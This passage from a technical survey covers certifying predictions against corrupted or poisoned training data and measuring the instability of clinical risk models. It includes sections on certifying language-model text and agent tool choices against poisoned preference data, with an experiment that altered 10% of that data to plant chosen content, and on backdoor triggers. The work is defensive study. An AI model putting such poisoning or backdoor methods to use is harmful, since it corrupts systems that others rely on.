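as Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, restate the rule. The largest such k is ⌈(V₁ − V₂)/2⌉ − 1, which is also the formula for the eleven-neighbour vote.

The program has to choose each record's part from the content of that record alone. If it put the first 200 records in one part and the next 200 in another, a record inserted at the top of the list would push another record across every boundary and change all 50 parts. Even when the choice depends only on content, replacing a record can remove one from one part and add one to another, which can change two votes. The vote of 33 to 17 therefore survives only three replacements, or four if a tie keeps the current class.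 Relabelling a record also counts as a replacement, unless the rule for choosing the part ignores the label, in which case the record stays in its part and only one vote can change.

The proof requires only that the same part of the data always produces the same model. Each model can be a deep network, and the analyst can even choose its settings using that model's part of the data. Because the proof covers such a wide range of models, it assumes the worst case, that a single bad record can always change its model's vote. A model trained on 200 records will often give the same answer after one error, so the true radius of the 33 to 17 vote may be well above seven.

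Even a unanimous vote of 50 models survives only 24 errors, and a unanimous vote of 500 survives 249. The largest share of the data that can be wrong is about 1/(2m), where m is the number of records in each part. With 200 records per part, the vote can withstand errors in at most about 0.25% of the data. If 2% of the records might be wrong, each part would have to contain fewer than 25 records. If the size of the parts is fixed, the number of tolerable errors grows in proportion to the size of the data set. Dividing the same data into more parts also raises the limit, but each model then has fewer records to learn from.

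The loss can be severe for unusual patients. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 patients had a rare metabolic disorder, and 9 of them deteriorated. At least 40 of the 50 parts contain none of these 10 patients, so a logistic regression trained on such a part would give a new patient with the disorder the ordinary risk of about 20%. At most nine models can predict high risk, so the vote is at least 41 to 9 for low risk and survives any 15 insertions or deletions. A single model trained on all the records, however, puts the risk at 90%. The certificate is valid, but the low-risk prediction is probably wrong. This illustrates the lethal dose conjecture, in which each part must be large enough for a model to learn the kind of case it is predicting.

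If one clinic has miscoded a disease in 500 records and the program scatters those records over all 50 parts, the certificate no longer guarantees anything. The hospital could instead make each part from all the records of one clinic. A vote of 33 to 17 would then survive errors in every record from any seven clinics, provided that the records name the right clinic. But a model trained on one clinic's patients may predict poorly for everyone else's.

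### Certificates for generated text

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A wrong training record that changes the third token can therefore change the rest of the text. Ghitu and Wicker handle this by having all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. If k errors cannot change the winner at any of the first L positions, the first L tokens will stay the same.

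They tested this on pretrained language models. They split a set of human preferences between pairs of responses into 20 parts and trained a copy of the model further on each part. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the first token is certain to stay the same.

| Changed records | OLMo-1B, plain vote | OLMo-1B, run-off | Gemma2-2B, plain vote | Gemma2-2B, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
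| 1 | 95% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 5 | 70% | 96% | 45% | 91% |
| 9 | 46% | 62% | 10% | 42% |

In 2023, Rezaei and colleagues proposed a refinement called the run-off election. After an ordinary vote, every model votes again between the two leading candidates, so models that first chose a less popular candidate can add to the winner's majority. A run-off doesn't help when there are only two classes, such as high and low risk, because the second vote would be the same as the first.

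Twenty models can withstand at most nine errors, and in a plain vote they must all agree to withstand that many. The guarantees for longer text are much weaker. For OLMo-1B with a run-off, the certified opening of the text averaged eight tokens for one changed record and less than one token for nine.

The wording of a text can change without changing its meaning, so Ghitu and Wicker also ask how many errors it would take to produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models cast 12 votes for token A, 6 for B and 2 for C, and only C is harmful. Moving three votes from A to B ties them at nine, so A is certain to survive only two errors. Five votes must move from A to C before those two tie at seven, so the text is safe from C for up to four errors. With this less demanding criterion, the certified length averaged 20 to 25 tokens for one changed record and 8 to 9 tokens for nine changed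 records.

By considering 100 prompts together, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that, with nine records changed, 93–99% of responses would not begin with the attacker's chosen token. When they certified each prompt separately, they could guarantee this for only 26–55%. The joint figure can be higher because one set of errors may be unable to change all the responses at once. But it doesn't show which responses are safe, so it can't be used to tell whether one patient's prediction is robust.

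Their largest test concerned software agents that choose which external tool to use. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and adapted a language model with about a billion parameters to each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a different valid tool call. The models chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the original model before this training. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much dividing the data reduced accuracy.

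Training and setting up the 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because the processor ran the models one after another. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require more hardware. Adapting only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of changes needed fell to 163.

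These certificates cover only the data used for the additional training. All 500 models start from the same original language model, so an error in the text it was trained on could affect every vote.

### Decision trees and sets of possible data

Certifying a single ordinary model is harder, because one wrong record can affect all of it. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) tackles the problem for these trees by calculating with ranges that cover every allowed data set.

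Their example has 13 records, each with one number x and a label, white or black. The tree splits the records only by whether x is at most 10. Seven of the nine records with x ≤ 10 are white and two are black, while the four records with larger numbers are all black. The tree therefore classifies a new case with x = 5 as white.

Suppose that up to two of the 13 records do not belong in the data. There are 92 ways to remove at most two, so a computer could build a tree for each. The researchers' program, Antidote, instead computes a range for how well each possible question separates the two labels, and x ≤ 10 remains a best question whichever records are removed. At least five white records then remain where x ≤ 10, out of at most nine records, so the share of white is at least 5/9. At most two black records remain there, out of at least seven, so the share of black is at most 2/7. Since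 5/9 is greater than 2/7, the prediction is white in every case.

The real minimum for white is 5/7, because removing two white records also reduces the total. Antidote computes 5/9 because it combines the smallest possible number of white records with the largest possible total, although the two cannot occur together. The table extends the calculation to more removals, assuming the tree's question stays the same.

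| Records removed | Lowest share of white, from ranges | Highest share of black, from ranges | Certified? | Actual worst vote, white to black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.29 | yes | 5 to 2 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.33 | yes | 4 to 2 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | no | 3 to 2 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.50 | no | 2 to 2 |

With four removals, white still wins every possible vote, but the ranges are too wide to prove it.

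The ranges get wider in deeper trees. If the missing records could change which question the tree uses, Antidote has to follow the new case through every candidate question and combine the results. In an example from Drews and colleagues with two candidate questions and at most one missing record, combining the results produced a set of nine records from which up to five could be missing. Antidote can also keep the results separate, which is more precise, but their number may grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

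Drews and colleagues tested trees of one to four levels, including trees trained on 13,007 images to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. With two levels, Antidote certified the predictions for 38 of 100 test images against the removal of any 64 training images, or 0.5% of the data. The proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered around 10^174 possible training sets. For one image of a seven, Antidote certified the prediction against 192 removals in 90 seconds. The predictions for the other 62 images may also be robust to 64 removals, since a proof can fail when the ranges are too wide or the computer runs out of memory or time.

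### An exact answer for linear models with wrong labels

If only the labels can be wrong and the model is a linear regression, no approximation is necessary. Meyer and colleagues use the fact that the prediction for a new case is a weighted sum of the training labels,

ŷ = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ,

where the weights depend only on the features of the training records and of the new case. Changing label yᵢ by δ moves the prediction by exactly zᵢδ, whatever happens to the other labels. The worst k errors are therefore those with the k largest effects in the harmful direction, and a program can find them by sorting.

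In the earlier dose example, the data from six patients gave a line through the origin with a slope of 0.4, so a new patient whose dose is 2 units above the usual one has a predicted benefit of 0.8. The weight of each training patient's outcome in this prediction is their dose x divided by 10, which is 0.3 for patient A and 0.2 for patient B. Suppose any recorded outcome might be wrong by up to 2 points. An error in A's outcome can lower the prediction by 0.6, to 0.2, and an error in B's can lower it by another 0.4, to −0.2. No other single error has a larger effect than A's, so one error can't make the prediction negative but two can, and the radius is exactly 1.

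Meyer and colleagues used linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients to classify cases in three data sets: mortgage applications, incomes above or below $50,000 in Wisconsin, and handwritten ones and sevens. The table gives the percentage of test cases whose classification stays the same no matter which labels are wrong.

| Wrong labels | Mortgages | Incomes | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
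| 0.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.5% | 79.4% | 67.8% | 93.1% |
| 1% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 84.4% |
| 2% | 33.7% | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 13.1% |

Because the method is complete, any prediction it can't prove robust can be changed by a small set of errors. If 1% of the labels could be wrong, about half of the income predictions could change.

These percentages depend heavily on which labels might be wrong. When Meyer and colleagues allowed errors in 12% of all the income labels, no prediction was robust. When they allowed only errors that had placed Black people in the lower income class, over 95% were robust, partly because fewer than 2% of the records are for Black people and so few labels could change. When they allowed only errors that had placed white people in the higher class, more than 60% were robust.

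A faster version computes a range for each coefficient once and then applies the ranges to every new case. For 10,000 income predictions, it took 31 seconds and the exact method took 384. But because the ranges are computed separately, they allow combinations of coefficients that no single data set could produce. In one comparison with errors in 2% of the labels, the exact method certified 80% of cases as robust, while the faster version certified none.

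Giving up a little accuracy can make a model's predictions a good deal more robust. To compare the two methods, Meyer and colleagues used a penalty that kept accuracy within 2% of the best they could achieve. At 1% wrong labels, even the faster method then certified over 60% of the income predictions, compared with an exact figure of 51% for the most accurate model.

### Bounding every step of training

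Deep networks have no formula that gives the prediction directly from the labels. Their training starts from some initial parameters and adjusts them in many small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of records, computes how each record would change the parameters (its gradient), and moves the parameters according to the average. Sosnin and colleagues replace each parameter with an interval that contains every value it could have under any allowed corruption. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, repeats four operations:

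1. Compute the range of the network's outputs for each record in the batch, given the current intervals.
2. Use these outputs to compute a range for each record's gradient.
3. Find the lowest and highest possible average gradient if up to n of the records are missing, altered or replaced.
4. Move both ends of each parameter's interval by the corresponding amounts.

After the last step, the program computes the range of possible scores for the new case. If the whole range lies on one side of the decision threshold, the prediction cannot change.

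This example applies these operations to a model whose single parameter, θ, is the length of stay it predicts for every patient. The training data are stays of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 days, and one of them may not belong. Each training step moves θ a tenth of the way towards the average stay. The average is lowest, at 2.5 days, without the 10-day stay and highest, at 4.75 days, without the 1-day stay. θ starts at 0, so the first step takes it to between 0.25 and 0.475.

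| Steps | True range of θ (days) | Range from interval arithmetic (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.475 | 0.25 to 0.475 |
| 10 | 1.6 to 3.1 | 0.6 to 4.2 |
| 20 | 2.2 to 4.2 | −3.3 to 9.6 |
| 50 | 2.5 to 4.7 | −127 to 135 |

The true range of θ settles as training converges, but the range computed with interval arithmetic eventually grows by about 10% at every step. Each update replaces θ with θ − 0.1(θ − average). Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of θ as separate numbers, so it can combine the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other.

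The guarantee is also looser for networks with many parameters, because the method picks the most harmful n records separately for each parameter, although any real data set would be missing the same n records for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. Larger batches help because n records make up a smaller share of the average. A hospital with more data could therefore increase the batch size and certify more errors, but training for longer would weaken the guarantee.

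The interval version typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. Sosnin and colleagues also describe tighter versions that track how the parameters depend on one another, but these require much more computation.

The certificate assumes that the errors don't change the initial parameters, the order of the records or the training settings, so it doesn't cover an error that would have led the analyst to choose a different number of training passes. If the errors can include arbitrary false records, the analyst also has to cap every component of every gradient at a fixed size during training, because one false record could otherwise have an unlimited gradient.

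### Exact answers for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the growing intervals by writing the entire training run as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each record marks whether it is corrupt, and at most n of these variables can be "yes". Equations connect the records to the gradients at each step, the final parameters and the predictions. A general-purpose solver then searches for the corruption that does the most damage.

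Each corruption that the solver finds sets a lower limit on the maximum damage to the model. The solver also calculates an upper limit, which it lowers by dividing the problem into cases and discarding those that cannot do more damage than the most damaging corruption already found. When the two limits are equal, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the upper limit still proves that no allowed corruption can do more damage than that.

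The experiments used only linear models and allowed the solver one hour on eight processor threads.

| Data | Training records | Features | Corruption tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 80 | 4 | 8 records replaced with arbitrary ones |
| Half-moons (synthetic) | 100 | 9 | labels flipped |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | 50 outcomes changed by up to 0.5 |

For the half-moons, the solver could prove the exact worst case only for up to five wrong labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. The solver doesn't have to try them all, but its upper limits become looser as the number of errors grows. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues give this as the reason it failed beyond five.

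On these data sets, the faster interval methods could not guarantee that even one test case would be classified correctly. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the data sets, since the interval methods had worked on larger ones. The exact method is currently too slow for the larger data sets on which the interval methods work best.

### Errors in both the training data and the new case

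In a backdoor attack, someone alters training records so that a particular mark on a new case, such as a small pattern in an image, triggers a wrong prediction. A certificate must therefore cover changes to both the training data and the new case. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) trains thousands of models on random samples of the data, adds random noise to the records and to the new case, and takes a vote among the models' predictions.

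Sampling helps because most models train on few of the corrupted records. Suppose 50 of 10,000 records are corrupt and each model trains on 100 records drawn at random with replacement. About 61% of the models then train on no corrupt records, so the errors can change at most about 39% of the votes. A class with 90% of the votes therefore keeps its majority. If the attacker can make only small changes to each record, the added noise also masks part of their effect in the samples that do contain corrupt records.

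Rose and Oprea certified that over 45% of test images of ones and sevens would be classified correctly even if an attacker made small changes to 2% of the training images and to the test image. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise but trains on all the data, could certify nothing useful once more than 0.5% of the training images were corrupt. The advantage of adding noise shrinks as the permitted changes get larger, and on images of all ten digits it had nearly disappeared when the permitted change was doubled. Noise also lowers accuracy on clean data, and adding noise to the labels helped only in tasks with two classes.

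The guarantee is probabilistic because a finite number of models can only estimate the vote that infinitely many would produce. Rose and Oprea used 10,000 models for the digits and accepted a 0.1% chance of error in the estimate. They acknowledge that training so many models takes a lot of computation.

### Whether the guarantee covers the model in use

These certificates cover particular models, such as a vote of 50 models or a tree with two levels, and a hospital may already use a different one. A certificate for the vote guarantees nothing about a single model trained on all the records. That model may give the same patient a different prediction, one that depends on only a few records.

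The hospital could use the vote itself to make its predictions, so that the certificate covers what the doctor sees. This seems most attractive when there is plenty of data for each part and a short delay doesn't matter. Voting may also protect against more errors than the certificate covers. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data to try to make their models insert content about a chosen subject. That is far more than the nine records that a vote among 20 models can be guaranteed to withstand. Where the attack worked best, it succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% against the vote. Another attack might do better, since the certificate doesn't cover that many altered records.

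Drews and colleagues respond to the objection by certifying an existing learning algorithm without changing it. Abstract Gradient Training can do the same for deleted records, and the mixed-integer method can do so for every kind of error it covers. But these methods currently work only for shallow trees, short training runs or very small linear models. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues present the mixed-integer method, which is exact, as a proof of concept that can show where faster methods lose precision. It is reasonable to use it that way, but it can't certify a model trained on a hospital's 10,000 records.

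Meyer and colleagues argue that results for linear models apply more widely, because many neural networks consist of an encoder, which turns the input into numerical features, followed by a linear layer. The exact analysis is valid for this last layer as long as the doubtful labels did not influence the encoder. A hospital could meet this condition by using an encoder trained elsewhere and fitting only the last layer to its own records. The certificate would cover wrong labels in those records but not errors in the data used to train the encoder.

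## Retraining on varied samples to measure sensitivity

Retraining works for any model that is practical to train many times. The analyst alters the data, retrains the model and records how much a prediction changes. This requires no formula for the model and no access to its inner workings.

### Leaving out one record, or redrawing them all

Leave-one-out refitting removes one record, retrains the model on the other n − 1, and repeats this for every record. This gives n new scores for each patient. The largest difference from the patient's original score is the exact local sensitivity to one deletion. If no new score crosses the threshold, and the analyst kept the random seed fixed, the prediction survives any single deletion.

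In the earlier dose example, the fit to all six patients had a slope of 0.4. Refitting the model leaving out each patient in turn gives slopes from −0.09 (without patient A) to 0.75 (without patient F), and only removing A changes the sign. Because of masking, removing patients one at a time cannot establish what would happen if two were removed together.

The bootstrap changes far more of the data at once. It draws n records from the original n with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. A given record is left out with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. For the six patients there are 46,656 equally likely sequences of draws, and 24% of them give a negative slope.

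In large data sets, the influence function connects the two methods. The number of times a record appears in a bootstrap sample has a variance of about 1, so to first order the standard deviation of the refitted result is

σ = √(ψ₁² + ψ₂² + … + ψₙ²),

where ψ_i is the influence of record i. One record with an influence of 0.1 gives the same σ as 10,000 records with influences of 0.001 each. Leave-one-out refitting distinguishes these cases easily, since the largest change is 0.1 in one and 0.001 in the other.

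### A bootstrap procedure for clinical models

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend the following procedure for anyone who develops a model that estimates patients' risks:

1. Use the finished model to estimate the risk p_i of every patient i in the development data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size as those data.
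3. Develop a new model on this sample in exactly the same way as the original.
4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are B new models, with B at least 200.
6. Store each patient's original risk alongside the B new ones.
7. Summarise the differences in plots and averages.

The third step has to include any selection of variables and tuning of settings, since these can also change with the data. The main summary for one patient is the mean absolute prediction error,

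MAPE_i = (|p_1i − p_i| + |p_2i − p_i| + … + |p_Bi − p_i|)/B,

where p_bi is the risk from the b-th new model. Despite the name, it measures disagreement with the original model, because nobody knows the patient's true risk.

A prediction instability plot places each patient on the horizontal axis by their original risk and shows all B new risks as a column of points at that position. If the model is stable, the points lie close to the diagonal. Lines through the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles mark the middle 95% of the new risks. Riley and Collins call this range a stability interval and avoid the term "confidence interval", which would suggest that it probably contains a true risk.

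They distinguish four levels of stability and illustrate them with a simulation. Half the simulated population has the outcome, and a model can use one informative predictor and ten irrelevant ones. The models are logistic regressions with a LASSO penalty, which shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero. The table shows how much 1,000 models differed when each was trained on a fresh sample of 100 people.

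| Level | What should be stable | Variation with samples of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean risk in the population | 0.42 to 0.58 for 95% of models |
| 2 | Distribution of risks | Shape differed noticeably between models |
| 3 | Mean risk in a subgroup (low values of the predictor) | Mostly 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 4 | Risk of one person, truly about 0.5 | 0.14 to 0.85 |

With samples of 5,000, the mean risk varied only from 0.49 to 0.51, and the predicted risk for a person whose true risk was 0.5 stayed within about 0.1 of that value. With samples of 385, the minimum for estimating the overall risk to within 0.05, the first two levels were fairly stable, but individual predictions still varied widely. A sample large enough to estimate the average risk reliably can therefore be much too small for a doctor to rely on one patient's predicted risk.

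### The range of risks one patient could receive

Riley and Collins applied the procedure to GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. They developed models on the full data and on random subsets. The last column gives the approximate range of bootstrap risks for patients with a particular original risk.

| Patients | Model | Candidate predictors | Average MAPE | Original risk → bootstrap range |
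|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 | Logistic regression | 7 | 0.0027 | narrow throughout |
| 300 | Logistic regression | 7 | 0.030 | 0.5 → 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 752 | Logistic regression | 27, of which 20 irrelevant | 0.038 | 0.3 → 0.05 to 0.7 |
| 752 | LASSO | 27, of which 20 irrelevant | 0.029 | 0.3 → 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 752 | LASSO | 7 | 0.019 | 0.4 → 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 752 | Random forest, default settings | 7 | 0.047 | 0.1 → 0 to 0.5 |
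| 752 | Random forest, shallow trees | 7 | 0.019 | similar to LASSO with 7 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Limiting the trees to three levels cut the average disagreement by more than half. Setting aside 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate this shallow forest raised the disagreement to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients remained to build the trees.

For ordinary logistic regression with seven predictors, the average MAPE was 11 times as large with 300 patients as with 40,830. The larger data set has 136 times as many patients, and the square root of 136 is 11.7, so MAPE fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. At that rate, halving MAPE takes four times as many patients.

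In a second analysis of the same trial, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, fitted a model with eight predictors and a LASSO penalty. For a patient with an original predicted risk of 0.2, the bootstrap models gave risks between 0.15 and 0.25 when trained on all the data. With only 500 patients in the training data, the range was about 0 to 0.8.

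Common measures of a model's quality gave little sign of this. The c-statistic is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. For 95% of the models from the 500 patients, it was between 0.77 and 0.82. Models can rank patients about equally well overall and still give the same patient different risks. The average MAPE can also be misleading. It was only 0.023, but that is about a third of the average risk of 0.07, and one patient's MAPE was 0.14.

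### From a range of risks to a flip rate

Suppose a model gives a patient a 12% risk of death, and the hospital treats everyone whose risk is at least 10%. The analyst refits the model on 200 bootstrap samples, and 62 of the new models put the patient below 10%, a flip rate of 31%. Riley and Collins call this rate the classification instability index. It estimates the probability that a model developed on another sample would have put the patient on the other side of the threshold.

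If the refitted risks follow a normal distribution centred on the original risk, the flip rate is approximately Φ(−m/σ), where m is the margin, σ is the standard deviation of the refitted risks, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a flip rate of 31% corresponds to a σ of about 4 points. Four times as much data would halve σ and reduce the flip rate to about 16%, and sixteen times as much would reduce it to about 2%.

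The number of refits limits the precision of the estimate. With 200 refits, a measured flip rate of 31% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Even if none of the 200 models disagrees with the original, the true flip rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

Other researchers use similar names for different quantities. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) defines the empirical decision flip rate as the share of pairs of refitted models that disagree. In the example, 62 × 138 = 8,556 of the 19,900 pairs disagree, which gives 43%. This rate cannot go much above 50%, however unstable the prediction is. *Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization* uses "decision-flip rate" for the share of people whose decision changes across the refits, so this patient would count as one person who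 flips.

### Retraining on the same data with another seed

Miller and Blume tried to separate the effect of changing the data from that of changing the random seed, which can determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its training records. They trained each kind of model 100 times on different samples, then 100 times on one fixed sample with different random seeds. After each run, they estimated the risks of the same 10,000 test cases. They did this with training sets of 500 and 5,000 records.

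They measure spread by the width of the empirical prediction interval, which is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of one person's 100 predicted risks. In their simulated data, three of the five predictors carried information about the outcome. All the models had similar accuracy, between 72% and 74% with 500 records and about 74% with 5,000. The table gives the average widths for people whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5.

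| Model | Parameters | New data, 500 | New data, 5,000 | New seed only, 500 | New seed only, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 6 | 0.260 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random-order training | 6 | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression with squares and products | 21 | 0.407 | 0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 281 | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.069 |
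| Neural network, two hidden layers | 33,841 | 0.491 | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.093 |

With 500 records, the larger neural network could give the same person risks almost 50 points apart, compared with 26 for the simplest logistic regression.

Miller and Blume conclude that for neural networks, changing the seed alone can move individual risks by an amount comparable to resampling all the data. The table only partly supports this. For the larger network, changing the seed produced 28% of the width that new data did at 500 records and 60% at 5,000.

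Changing the seed and changing the data gave the most similar widths in a logistic regression with only six parameters, at 0.105 for the seed and 0.114 for new data. With the penalty used, this model has a single best solution, so the seed variation must arise because training in random order doesn't settle exactly on that solution. A deterministic solver removes this variation completely. The results therefore don't support attributing seed variation to the number of parameters alone.

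More data affected the two kinds of variation differently. For the larger network, ten times as many records cut the width from new data by a factor of 3.2, or about √10. The width from new seeds fell by only a third for that network and rose for the logistic regression with random-order training. *Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization* also reports that individual predictions can remain unstable as the training set grows.

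Miller and Blume repeated the experiment on GUSTO-I, with a treatment threshold near 7%. Neural networks again varied more than logistic regression. Much of the variation was among patients whose predicted risks were so far above the threshold that their classification seldom changed. A patient whose estimates range from 30% to 60% would receive treatment either way, although a doctor might discuss the prognosis quite differently at 30% than at 60%.

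Seed variation also makes it harder to test whether a wrong record matters. If a prediction moves from 12% to 9% after someone corrects a record, the change may come entirely from the seed, unless the analyst kept the seed fixed or compared averages over many seeds.

### Low flip rates and small radii

Refitting on bootstrap samples can be a weaker test than deliberately removing three records, even though each sample leaves out about 37% of the records, because chance decides which ones are omitted. The probability that a sample omits all of k particular records is about e^(−k), which is 5% for three records and 0.005% for ten. If a prediction flips only when ten particular records are all missing, 200 refits will almost certainly not show it. If it flips when three particular records are missing, around ten of the 200 models will disagree, and an analyst may well regard a flip rate of 5%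 as acceptable.

Wrong labels are even easier to miss, because the bootstrap never changes a label. Suppose that 5 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a rare disorder and all five deteriorated. A simple model predicts a patient's risk as the share of patients with the same disorder who deteriorated, or as the overall risk of 20% if it has no data on the disorder. It predicts a risk of 100% for a new patient with the rare disorder, which is above the threshold of 50%. The prediction flips only in bootstrap samples that contain none of the five patients, so the flip rate is only about 0.7%. But if three of the five labels are wrong, correcting them lowers the predicted risk to 40% and flips the prediction.

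The reverse can happen with a large group of similar patients. Suppose that 1,020 of 10,000 similar patients deteriorated, a share of 10.2%, and the threshold is 10%. The share varies between bootstrap samples with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so about a quarter of the refitted models put the patient below the threshold. But someone would have to relabel 21 of the deteriorated patients to bring the original share below 10%.

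| Similar patients | Deteriorated | Threshold | Flip rate | Wrong labels the prediction survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.7% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1,020 | 10% | 25% | 20 |

If the hospital is sure that at most ten labels are wrong, those errors cannot change the second prediction, despite its high flip rate. The flip rate is still useful because it shows that another equally good sample of patients could easily have led to a different decision.

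The two measures also diverge as data sets grow, because the bootstrap standard deviation shrinks but the effect of removing a fixed fraction of the records does not. If influences are normally distributed, removing the most influential 1% of records moves a result by about 2.7 bootstrap standard deviations with 10,000 records and about 27 with a million, according to Broderick and colleagues' benchmark. With a million records, a prediction could be ten standard deviations from its threshold and never flip in any practical number of refits, yet flip when a carefully chosen 1% of the records is removed.

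The bootstrap can also miss systematic errors, such as one clinic's miscoding of a disease, because nearly every sample will contain the same wrong codes in about the same proportion. The refitted models may then agree closely and all be wrong. Riley and Collins warn that the bootstrap examines stability only in the population the development data came from, so its value depends on how well those data represent the patients the model is for. Miller and Blume list label noise among the sources of uncertainty their measures don't cover.

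### How much a test can establish about an unknown algorithm

The bootstrap describes how predictions vary in one data set. A hospital might also want to know whether its training program is stable in general, for future samples and future patients. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable at sample size n if

P(|f_n(X) − f_{n−1}(X)| > ε) ≤ δ.

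Here f_n is the model trained on n random records, f_{n−1} is the model trained on the same records without the last one, and X is a new case. Both models use the same random seed. For a risk model with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, removing a random record may change a random patient's predicted risk by more than 5 percentage points in at most 10% of cases. This requirement is milder than requiring a prediction to survive the three most damaging errors.

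Their theorem assumes that the records are independent draws from one unknown population, and that their order doesn't affect the algorithm's behaviour, apart from chance. A black-box test may run the algorithm any number of times on real, resampled or invented data, but may not examine its code. The test must also be valid without further assumptions, which means that for every unstable combination of algorithm and population, it must wrongly report stability with probability at most α.

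One such test splits the N available labelled records into κ = N/n separate sets of n. It trains the algorithm on each set with and without one record, and reports stability if few of the predictions move by more than ε. Its power, the probability that it recognises a stable algorithm, is

α·((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ,

up to a maximum of 1, where δ* is the true probability of a large change. The formula holds when δ* is zero or when the test can report stability only if it sees no large change at all. Kim and Barber prove that no valid black-box test can have more power than this formula allows, however cleverly it resamples the data. For α = 5%, δ = 10% and an algorithm whose predictions never move by more than ε, the limits are:

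| Available records, as a multiple of n | Highest possible power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 8.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 29 | 100% |

If the hospital trains its model on all its records, κ is 1, and the best test is barely better than declaring the algorithm stable at random 5% of the time. For a model trained on 10,000 records, the hospital would need about 290,000 records to be certain of recognizing a stable algorithm. With δ = 1%, it would need about 3 million.

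The proof compares the algorithm with an almost identical one that becomes erratic whenever its training set of n records contains one special value. If this value appears in slightly more than 10% of such training sets, the second algorithm is unstable. But almost 90% of the time, a hospital with only n records will have none with this value, and a test cannot distinguish the two algorithms. If the test correctly classifies the stable algorithm as stable with probability q, it will wrongly classify the unstable one as stable with probability of about 0.9q or more. A valid test can make this error at most 5% of the time, so q can be at most about 5%/0.9, or 5.6%.

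The argument requires a value that the test never tries, which is easy to find when measurements can take infinitely many values. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend it to finite data, such as yes-or-no answers, and to a limited computing budget. They measure the budget as the total number B of training records over all runs. For algorithms that may use random numbers, the power is at most

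α·((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^(B/n),

so a test needs many full-sized training runs even when data are plentiful. Separate limits depend on the amount of data and on how many different values the features and outcomes can take.

A test can avoid the limits on data only if it can try essentially every possible value. Ten yes-or-no features allow only 1,024 possible patients, so a test could include them all, but 30 features allow over a billion. A thousand training runs on 10,000 records each use 10 million records, which cover at most 1% of those possibilities and so relax the limit by only about 1%.

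Collecting more data doesn't help if the hospital trains its model on all of it, because κ remains 1. Luo and Barber point out that many algorithms probably become more stable as n grows, but a test can't confirm even that instability is below a fixed level when the available data or computing budget grows only in proportion to n. The extra data help only if the hospital wants to test the algorithm's stability at a much smaller sample size.

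Despite these results, an analyst can still measure the stability of one prediction on the data in hand, since leave-one-out refitting gives the exact effect of deleting each data point. The limits apply to conclusions about a whole population drawn from trial runs of an unknown program. Someone who can study the algorithm may be able to prove that it is stable, as researchers have done for nearest neighbours and for ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Knowing only that the fitted models are linear hardly helps, according to Kim and Barber, because the process that selects the linear model can still be arbitrarily complicated.

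### Stability from bagging

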